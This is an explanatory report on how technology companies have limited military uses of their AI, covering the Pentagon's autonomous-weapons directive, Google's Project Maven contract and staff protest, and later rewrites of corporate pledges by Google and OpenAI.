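# Company limits on fully autonomous weapons, from Google's Project Maven to the Pentagon contracts of 2026

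## What a fully autonomous weapon is, and where a company can set a limit

Since 2018, technology companies have sold AI to the US military, refused to sell it, or sold it on conditions. One recurring condition concerns fully autonomous weapons, the companies' usual phrase for weapons that select and attack a target with no human decision in between. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) broke with the AI company Anthropic over that condition and another on mass domestic surveillance. How much such a condition forbids depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, which companies rarely define in their contracts. The Pentagon's own definitions are narrower and stranger than most public argument assumes.

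### The Pentagon's categories

The Pentagon defines these weapons in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which it issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons by whether an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end the engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

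Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a "specific" target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent against three tanks that an operator has picked out is therefore semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if sent to hit any tank of that model in the valley.

In public debate, people mostly use different terms, saying that a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons, respectively. Under the directive, a supervised weapon is already autonomous, but a company that rules out "fully" autonomous weapons may or may not mean to rule out supervised ones.

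Decision-support software is a separate category. It finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide whether to strike. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so this software can fall outside it.

### One drone strike in five steps

Suppose a unit is using an armed drone to hunt a mobile missile launcher. A person or a machine has to find an object in the video, identify it as a launcher, select it as the target, authorise the use of force, and fire.

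| Step | Decision support | Semi-autonomous weapon | Operator-supervised weapon | Autonomous weapon without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Software | Software or operator | Software | Software |
| Identify | Software suggests, a person checks | Software or operator | Software | Software |
| Select | A person | Operator | Software | Software |
| Authorise | A person, for this strike | Operator, for this target or group | Commander, in advance; operator can stop the attack | Commander, in advance |
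| Fire | People, using a separate weapon | Software may time the shot and steer | Software | Software |

The directive's list of what software can do in a semi-autonomous weapon includes tracking and identifying potential targets, prioritizing selected targets, deciding when to fire and homing in on them. The operator only has to choose the target. In the autonomous columns, a commander still judges the situation and decides to launch the weapon, but no human makes any decision about this particular launcher.

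None of this requires modern AI. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Gregory Allen's 2022 paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. It circles an area for up to nine hours, waits for a radar signal that matches its stored library, and dives on the source.

The same weapon can also change category depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius, a drone from the arms company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on each target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous in use. A company that supplies software for such a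 drone cannot tell from the product alone which category the customer's use will fall into.

The same article describes a harder case. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches for them one by one, the directive does not make clear whether a human has selected those targets.

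There is little evidence that fully autonomous weapons have been used in combat. In 2025, Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone as autonomous, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that no military has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and that Russia has come closest. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (the most capable general-purpose kind) inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

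Those models already matter in decision support. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT can help troops identify likely targets, and Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US operation against Iran. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would still allow these uses as long as people made the final choices, even if they had only seconds for each one. CSIS argues for closing this gap by treating software as an autonomous weapon in its own right if it can pick targets and direct weapons without an operator. This definition would not cover tools that only make suggestions.

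### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, objects that neither version of the directive settles what level is appropriate or who decides. The vagueness is deliberate, and there is a case for it, because a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts for targets call for different handling. But a supplier that copies the phrase into a contract lets the customer decide what counts as appropriate.

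The directive is more concrete about testing. The Pentagon must test hardware and software in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. Later changes to the system require more testing. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The standard is an acceptable level of risk, which, as the glossary defines it, does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

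Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second.

The exemptions from senior review are broad. They cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vessels and vehicles, or drones against equipment such as incoming missiles. They also cover autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some electronic jamming does. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or mines at all. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in "cases of urgent military need", but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

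The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It also does not require a human to approve each strike, though many people in the military have believed it does. Allen quotes an army colonel working on counter-drone weapons who said in 2021 that policy obliged him to keep a human in the decision cycle, and a four-star general who held a similar view about lethal force against people. In 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That may be US military practice, but the directive's text does not require it.

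The 2023 version changed less than its length suggests. It added a working group to support the reviewers, tied AI-enabled weapons to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and exempted supervised weapons that defend drones. It also dropped a safeguard from the 2012 text, which Lawfare reproduces, that required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed not to select new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. However, a weapon meant to select new targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and need review.

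Human Rights Watch also worries that the new definition of an "unintended engagement" covers strikes on the wrong target but no longer covers unintended harm around the right one. This seems mistaken, because the full definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage. The group's concern about secrecy is better supported. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. By 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders, including suppliers, therefore have little way to know how strict the review is in practice.

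The directive is also Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking its suppliers. President Donald Trump ordered a revision in June 2026. A company that wants a limit to outlast such changes has to set one itself.

### Four places to put a limit

The most public place for a company to set a limit is a statement of principles, such as the list Google issued in 2018 after staff objected to its part in Project Maven, the Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone imagery with AI. The company's leaders can change the list whenever they like, and only they can enforce it. Customers haven't signed it, so they can't breach it. Staff, investors and journalists can embarrass a company that departs from its principles, which is sometimes enough to make it keep to them.

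A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a product. The company can normally change the policy on its own and can enforce it by cutting off an account, but only if it knows what the customer is doing. Anthropic's policy prohibits using Claude to incite violence or design weapons. Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Public reports do not establish whether that use broke the policy, but according to reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic had to ask the Pentagon how it was using the model. A company can also relax its policy for an important customer, and Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt much of its own for the Pentagon.

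Contracts are harder to change because both sides must usually agree. A use restriction is a contract term that forbids a named use even where the law allows it. A lawful-use clause instead lets the government use the product for "all lawful purposes" or "any lawful use". Normally only the parties can enforce either term, and outsiders seldom see the wording. A company that suspects a breach can complain, bring a claim or try to withdraw, but it first needs evidence, and in classified work the customer holds most of it. The government can usually end a contract it no longer wants.

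Technical safeguards can stop a forbidden use instead of merely prohibiting it. A company can train its model to refuse certain requests, screen requests with classifiers (separate programs that flag forbidden content), or keep the model on remote servers and off the weapon. While the company runs those servers, it can tighten or loosen the safeguards by itself, and they take effect without a lawyer or a court. But safeguards make mistakes, and users find ways around them. The company also has less control once the model is on a classified network that its staff cannot inspect. With edge deployment, where the model runs on the drone itself, the company may be unable to see any of its use, and a customer with full access to the model may be able to retrain it. Law and policy can reduce the company's control further. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military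 hands*, reports that the June 2026 memorandum bars companies from disabling models the military has deployed.

### How a model reaches the military

Which of these limits a company can use depends partly on how it sells its AI. In a direct sale, the company signs a contract with the Pentagon, as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI did in July 2025, for up to $200 million each. The company can then negotiate its own terms and question the Pentagon directly when it suspects a problem.

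A military office can also use a model through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft. The office's agreement is then with the provider, so the AI company's rules apply only to the extent that the provider has written them into its own terms. Because the provider runs the servers, it is better placed than the AI company to notice misuse or shut off access.

The longest route runs through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own system. Palantir, for example, builds the Maven Smart System, targeting and command software that grew out of Project Maven. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026. An officer using such a system may not know which company's model it uses. The AI company's contract is with the integrator, so a use restriction binds the military only if the integrator repeats it in its own contract and is willing to enforce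 it against its best customer. A company can also use more than one route. In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud. Eight months later Anthropic also had a direct Pentagon contract.

### Outline of events, 2017 to 2026

- April 2017: The Pentagon sets up Project Maven.
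- June 2018: Google decides not to renew its Maven contract and publishes principles that rule out AI for weapons.
- January 2023: The Pentagon reissues Directive 3000.09.
- January 2024 to February 2025: OpenAI removes a general ban on military use from its usage policy, and Google later drops its weapons pledge.
- July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI win Pentagon contracts.
- 9 January 2026: The Pentagon adopts a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) recounts.
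- 27 February 2026: Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders its designation as a supply chain risk, which shuts it out of defence work.
- 26 March and 8 April 2026: A federal court in California grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction; an appeals court in Washington then denies the company's separate request for a stay.
- 5 June 2026: Trump gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.
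- 30 September 2026: Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027 according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

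## Google and Project Maven, 2017 to 2019

On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wrote that the Pentagon had to "move much faster" on AI to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. The team's first, narrower job was to provide "vision algorithms for object detection, classification, and alerts" (quoted by GovConWire) so that the military could use the drone video it was collecting in the fight against the Islamic State.

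### What the software had to do

The drones filmed far more than analysts could watch. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, gives the example of five people staring at a screen all day and still missing a lot. Maven's software had to detect objects in the footage and classify each one as a vehicle, a person or something else. The Department of Defense started with 38 classes of object.

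The team first deployed algorithms in Somalia in late 2017. The software analysed each video frame separately, so an object's label flickered on and off as the software recognised it in one frame and missed it in the next, as Manson recounts in Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). Analysts soon stopped using it. After a Maven contractor worked alongside them to adjust it, the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The software was probably not Google's, because Google did not expect military analysts to start testing its product until June 2018.

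Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran Maven day to day, wanted it to do much more than label objects. He imagined a digital map that showed each detected object as a white dot, which an operator could click to get coordinates for a strike. Cukor hoped Google would build both the algorithms and the map, which Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war". He got no response from DeepMind, Google's London AI lab, and made no headway with Google Brain, another of its research groups. He then went to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Manson reports in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his backers meant from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, although Maven's public purpose was to sort through video.

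### The contract

Google Cloud won its part of Maven in September 2017, after what Aileen Black, of its defence sales team, called a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights". Black's emails, which appear in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), show that Google had no direct contract with the Pentagon. It worked for 18 months under ECS Federal, a Virginia company that held the main contract. The only contract term Black described barred press releases without mutual consent.

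When the work became public, Google played down its role. A spokesperson said the company was providing open-source TensorFlow APIs, which are programming tools from Google's free machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified images. The military could have used those tools without Google, but Google was also selling its engineers' time and skill. An internal timeline that The Intercept obtained describes a good deal of custom work. In October 2017 a Google team visited Beale Air Force Base to meet the analysts who would use the product. Engineers kept improving it with the military, including its user interface. They concentrated on detection, classification and limited tracking, and were considering how to handle "more challenging use-cases".

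Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million, according to the New York Times. Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018) gives a similar figure from an unnamed source. The figure in Black's emails from the previous September was higher.

| Amount | What it covered | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
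| $9 million | Google's contract | Greene to staff, as the New York Times reported |
| Less than $10 million | Google's share | What Google told employees, according to Reuters |
| $15 million over 18 months | Google's share | Black's email, in The Intercept |
| $25 million to $30 million | The whole deal | Black's email |
| $70 million | Maven's initial budget | Reuters |
| $250 million a year | Expected spending as the programme grew | Black's email |

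The Intercept took the $250 million to be revenue that Google expected for itself, but Black's wording, "spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", could refer to the whole programme. The difference between $9 million and $15 million hardly matters to a company of Google's size. The $9 million figure badly understates Maven's importance to Google, because the sales team valued the work that might follow. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, which led to a contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's cloud security certification, which Black described as "priceless". Amazon and Microsoft already offered clouds that could hold secret data, and Google did not. Google did not hide this motive completely. According to Reuters, officials told employees that they saw Maven as a gateway to more lucrative government work.

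In the email chain, Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist at Google Cloud, called the deal "red meat to the media" and worried about a story that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Black expected the news to leak and suggested that Google announce the deal on its own terms, but the company did not announce it.

### How staff found out, and what they asked for

Word spread inside Google in late February 2018. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, wrote about Maven in an internal blog post, according to a New York Times Magazine account excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Staff then discussed it on an internal mailing list. On 6 March the technology site Gizmodo made Google's involvement public in Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. Some employees were outraged, while others thought the project raised important ethical questions about machine learning. Conger and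 Cameron also noted that Eric Schmidt, until recently executive chairman of Google's parent company, chaired a Pentagon advisory board whose members had advised on Maven.

Greene assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" and "will not be used to launch weapons". Thousands of them responded in a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, which IT-Online (2018) printed in full. They asked him to cancel Maven immediately and to have Google publish and enforce a policy "stating that neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". They wrote that Greene's assurances excluded only a few direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for those too.

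Much of the letter was about Google's own interests. The signatories warned that Maven would damage the brand, make it harder to recruit, and place Google among arms suppliers such as Raytheon. They answered the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work by saying that Google was different because of its history, its motto "Don't Be Evil" and its reach into billions of people's lives.

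Published counts of the signatures vary, mostly because people kept signing. Gray (2018) notes in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that the New York Times reported more than 3,000 in April. The usual figure of about 4,000 comes from Gizmodo (2018), which reported "nearly 4,000" on 14 May. Reuters reported more than 4,600 by 1 June, citing one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Because the signatories demanded a general policy, Google could not satisfy them just by letting one contract lapse.

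Gizmodo was also the first to report, on 14 May, that "about a dozen" employees were resigning over Maven. It called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. The Intercept later wrote "nearly a dozen". Reuters reported at least 13, citing the same unnamed person who gave it the signature count.

Those leaving gave several reasons, which they collected in an internal document. Some thought that people, not algorithms, should do such sensitive and potentially lethal work. Some thought Google should do no military work at all. Others objected to management as much as to the drone work, saying executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen. In late February Google had said it was drafting a policy on uses of machine learning, and staff expected an update within weeks, but by mid-May they still had no policy. One person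 said that Google should have dealt with the ethics before signing. Another had realised that they "could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". Some also cited the company's sponsorship of a conservative political conference and its handling of diversity.

Laura Nolan, who also resigned over the project, later gave a simpler explanation to the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. She said that people who had joined to build general-purpose technology had not expected to work for a defence contractor.

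Outside support came in mid-May from academics, in an open letter reproduced in Casilli (2018), *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology*. Peter Asaro and Lucy Suchman, who had both testified on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, helped write it, as did Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. The letter asked Google to end the contract, give up military technology, keep users' personal data out of military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. Counts of its signatories differ because the list grew. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* quotes Gizmodo's figure of more than 90 on the day of release. The Intercept reported more than 700 by 1 June, and Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, reported more than 1,000 by that summer.

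### Whether the work was "non-offensive"

Google's main defence was that its technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". In April it added that the aim was to save lives and spare people tedious work. The claim about human review was accurate. People still chose the targets, so Maven was decision support and not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition or by the stricter ones that campaigners use. Hsu noted at the time, in *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*, that Maven's goals were not directly tied to such weapons.

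The term "non-offensive" was much harder to defend. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) pointed out that some drone operations rely on this kind of image analysis to identify people to hit with missiles. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon had asked bidders for a tool that would help analysts interpret drone footage to better target bombing strikes. Cukor's clickable dot had the same purpose. Although a label on a screen harms nobody by itself, an analyst might use it to choose whom to kill. Neither Google nor the Pentagon published the contract, so outsiders could not tell whether "non-offensive uses only" was a binding restriction or just Google's description of the work. Even with a binding restriction, Google would have faced the usual problem of finding out how the military used the product.

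Many of the protesters' objections applied as much to human-controlled drones as to autonomous ones. The staff letter opens with the belief that Google "should not be in the business of war". The academics objected to the US drone campaign itself, especially "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people based on patterns in their behaviour rather than anything it knows they have done. They argued that more accurate image analysis would not fix this. If the military treats every adult man in an area as a militant, software that reliably spots adult men may only help it make the same mistake faster.

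The academics also expected Maven to lead to autonomous weapons, because commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce or drop human review. The Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves, some of them armed. From there, the academics wrote, it was "just a short step" to letting drones kill without supervision. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who accepted some military uses of AI, made a similar technical point to Hsu, that the same recognition software could power an autonomous weapon if someone combined it with a vision-guided missile. Russell proposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, so that Google's researchers could work on defence without worrying about that use.

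Later evidence supports part of this prediction. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), officials wrote that as Maven's algorithms improved they "will move to the edge (on the sensor platform)". Manson told Hendrix that the team had been trying to put AI on drones, and perhaps even missiles, from the beginning, and that the campaigners' concerns were well founded. Human review could also become cursory. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." But a drone that labels objects on board is not an autonomous weapon if an operator still picks the target, and moving from one to the other was difficult. In 2026 Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition on autonomous drones had not yet been successful.

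### What Google conceded on 1 June 2018

By late May more than 700 employees had joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some were planning a public rally in San Francisco to coincide with a Google conference in July. On Friday 1 June, the day after The Intercept published the emails, Greene told the Google Cloud staff meeting that the company would not seek another Maven contract. According to the Gizmodo report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Plans Not To Renew its Contract for Project Maven*, Greene said that the backlash had been terrible for the company, that it would not choose to take on Maven now, and that it had taken the work when it was pursuing military business more aggressively.

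The protesters had asked Google to cancel the contract immediately, but it kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019. (The Associated Press (2018) gave the end of 2019, but The Intercept and Reuters both gave March, which is 18 months after September 2017.) Greene also did not promise that day to refuse other military AI contracts. On 7 June 2018, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons but left room for other military work. In a Google blog post the same day, Greene responded to calls to cancel Maven at once by saying that "Google Cloud honors its contracts", and listed cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare among the work Google would still do for government.

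Rasha Abdul Rahim of Amnesty International argued in *Why Project Maven is the litmus test for Google’s new principles* (2018) that Google had no excuse for not cancelling Maven immediately if it broke the new principles, and that the principles must have serious loopholes if it did not. A company can reasonably say that new principles apply only to new contracts, but Greene wrote that Google would fulfil its remaining obligations in a way "consistent with our AI principles". If Google could help the military find objects in drone video for nine more months without breaking its ban on AI for weapons, the ban still allowed a lot of decision support.

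Google's departure was not quite complete. In March 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice president for global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, though not on its specialised AI services. He said that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Excluding the AI services makes sense if the aim is to keep Google's engineers from building targeting software. But staff had asked for something broader, writing that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties.

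### The case against leaving

A Pentagon spokeswoman said only that it valued its relationships with all the companies and universities involved. The people who built Maven felt more strongly. Cukor believed American forces kept killing civilians, allies and their own troops by accident because they had enormous firepower but poor information. Human analysts got tired, and he thought software could help them see what they were missing. He also wanted defence spending to tie young AI companies to the United States so that they would not seek customers in China. On this view, a company that refused the work would leave soldiers with worse information without preventing the strikes.

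In 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had played no part in the strike, but a member of the Maven team later wrote on LinkedIn that all ten would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and blamed Google's resistance. This claim is hard to believe as stated. Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until its contract ended, more than two years before the strike, and the Maven team kept using them afterwards with another company maintaining them. Cukor did lose the "Google Earth for war" and had to start again with Palantir, so Google's departure probably delayed Maven somewhat. But nobody has shown that a better version of Maven would have been ready for that drone in Kabul, or that the drone's operators would have read the scene correctly with it.

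Supporters of Maven inside Google argued that it would save lives and might bring in government business. Greene organised several sessions at which employees heard speakers for and against the project, and wrote in June that "saving lives was the overarching intent". Google also described its tools as open source, which implied that quitting would achieve little because the military could keep using them. Looking back, Kraus makes a similar point, that the algorithms reached Afghanistan anyway and that Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place. But this argument conflicts with the one about Kabul, because the easier Google was to replace, the less its departure can have harmed the military.

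A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people always say such software will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to explain, because software can spot civilians whom a tired analyst would miss. It is harder to say how commanders will use the time the software saves them. If they check each target more carefully, fewer civilians may die, but if they strike more targets, total civilian deaths could rise even as each strike becomes more accurate.

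## Published pledges and how they were rewritten

Google published its AI principles on 7 June 2018, days after it decided to leave Maven. Google alone decided what these pledges meant, outsiders had no right to see how it applied them, and in 2025 it withdrew the ban on weapons by editing a web page. Other companies have made similar pledges in usage policies and open letters, and several have changed them too. The pledges differ a good deal in what they forbid, and few specifically cover fully autonomous weapons.

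### Google's 2018 principles

Google set out seven objectives for its AI, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people, and then listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"
- technology that gathers or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"
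- technology with a purpose that contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights
- technology likely to cause overall harm.

Google allowed an exception to the last of these, but not to its pledge on weapons. It would proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

The ban applied whether or not a weapon was autonomous, so it covered guidance software for a missile that a person aims as well as for a drone that picks its own targets. In that respect it was much stricter than the limit on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over in 2026.

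The ban was loose in other respects. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also left the ban's main terms undefined. For example, Colonel Cukor had wanted a clickable map from Google that would have given an operator coordinates for a strike. Google could have argued that the map's principal purpose was to organise information, and that a rescue team could also use it. A critic could have replied that software supplying coordinates for a strike directly facilitates injury. The principles don't settle this, and only Google was in a position to decide.

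The surveillance clause is even harder to apply, because governments routinely spy on each other and often on their own citizens, and Google did not name the norms it had in mind. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that Google was refusing "many kinds of weapons and surveillance". That is a fair summary, since Google's list did not rule out all of them.

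Google called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". It also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", so readers had some warning that the list might change.

### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. It announced new principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The new principles have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. According to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), the second includes a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

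Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. The G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had published their own frameworks. Manyika and Hassabis also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They concluded that companies and governments that shared democratic values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

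The first two reasons do little to explain why Google needed to remove the weapons ban. The ban restricted what AI could be used for, so it could have worked just as well for a technology in wide use, even though a general-purpose technology is hard to ban outright. The post also did not identify any outside framework that would replace the ban.

The third reason is better. If democratic governments need AI to defend themselves, a company that benefits from their protection may be wrong to refuse all weapons work. Cukor had made a similar case for Maven. But Google did not make this argument openly. The post contains neither the word "weapons" nor any mention of the deleted list. Readers learned of the deletion from news outlets such as SiliconANGLE (2025), which reported it the same day.

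Google now judges a weapons project much as it judges any other work, by asking whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks and whether the project is consistent with international law and human rights. It also considers whether the customer needs custom research or a widely available product. In 2018 it used a similar balancing test for general harms but did not apply it to weapons.

*Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) still describes how Google applies "our AI Principles". Google has kept that name, but the principles no longer include their best-known promise, which was not to develop AI for weapons.

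### Pledges that companies signed together

A company that signs a joint pledge can later withdraw its name but cannot quietly edit the text. In the summer of 2018, more than 160 companies and organisations signed the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), organised by the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) lists Google DeepMind and the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics among the signatories, but not Google itself. Hassabis and Elon Musk signed as individuals.

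This pledge is narrower than Google's principles were. Conn explains that it covers weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision to use lethal force. It excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, so a company could have signed it and continued working on Maven. The pledge probably does cover some operator-supervised weapons, because a person who can stop an attack but need not approve it has not made the final decision. It does not define "support", which could include renting computing power to a weapons maker.

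The organisers did not set up a body to judge breaches of the pledge. Hassabis did not break it by co-writing the February 2025 post, because dropping a ban on weapons is different from helping to build an autonomous one. The post also did not withdraw DeepMind's signature, so on paper the lab's narrow promise remained in force after Google dropped its broader one. Musk's case is less clear. His company xAI did not exist in 2018 and never signed, but Musk can hardly run a company without participating in what it does. xAI won a Pentagon contract in 2025. If the Pentagon used xAI's model in a lethal autonomous weapon, Musk would have broken the pledge, though there is no public evidence that it has.

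In 2022, six robot makers promised in an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. The companies were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese firm Unitree. They were worried about people who had publicised makeshift attempts to arm commercial robots. The promise covers remote-controlled guns as well as guns that fire by themselves, so it avoids the problem of defining autonomy.

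The letter is also unusual in mentioning enforcement. The companies promised to review their customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. But they limited the promise to their own kind of product, and added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. This means a signatory could supply parts for a military drone without obviously breaking its promise.

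### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) treated this as a blanket ban on military use. The policy could also be read as banning only military uses with a high risk of physical harm, which would allow paperwork, and US military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT for that. OpenAI had earlier declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban.

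That January, OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" in a general rewrite of the policy. It kept a rule against harming people, with developing or using weapons as an example. The company first said it wanted a clearer and more readable document. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, then told The Intercept that it also wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix would not say whether the new policy's rule against harm covered all military use. OpenAI's changelog still lists only clarity and more specific guidance as reasons for the rewrite.

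Lucy Suchman, who had helped write the academics' letter against Maven, thought the change from "warfare" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as it was not developing weapons in a narrow sense. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about such risks with OpenAI researchers, thought the company had moved from a standard of safety to one of legality. Suchman was largely right. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract in June 2025, and its *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect that October, still prohibited "weapons development, procurement, or use".

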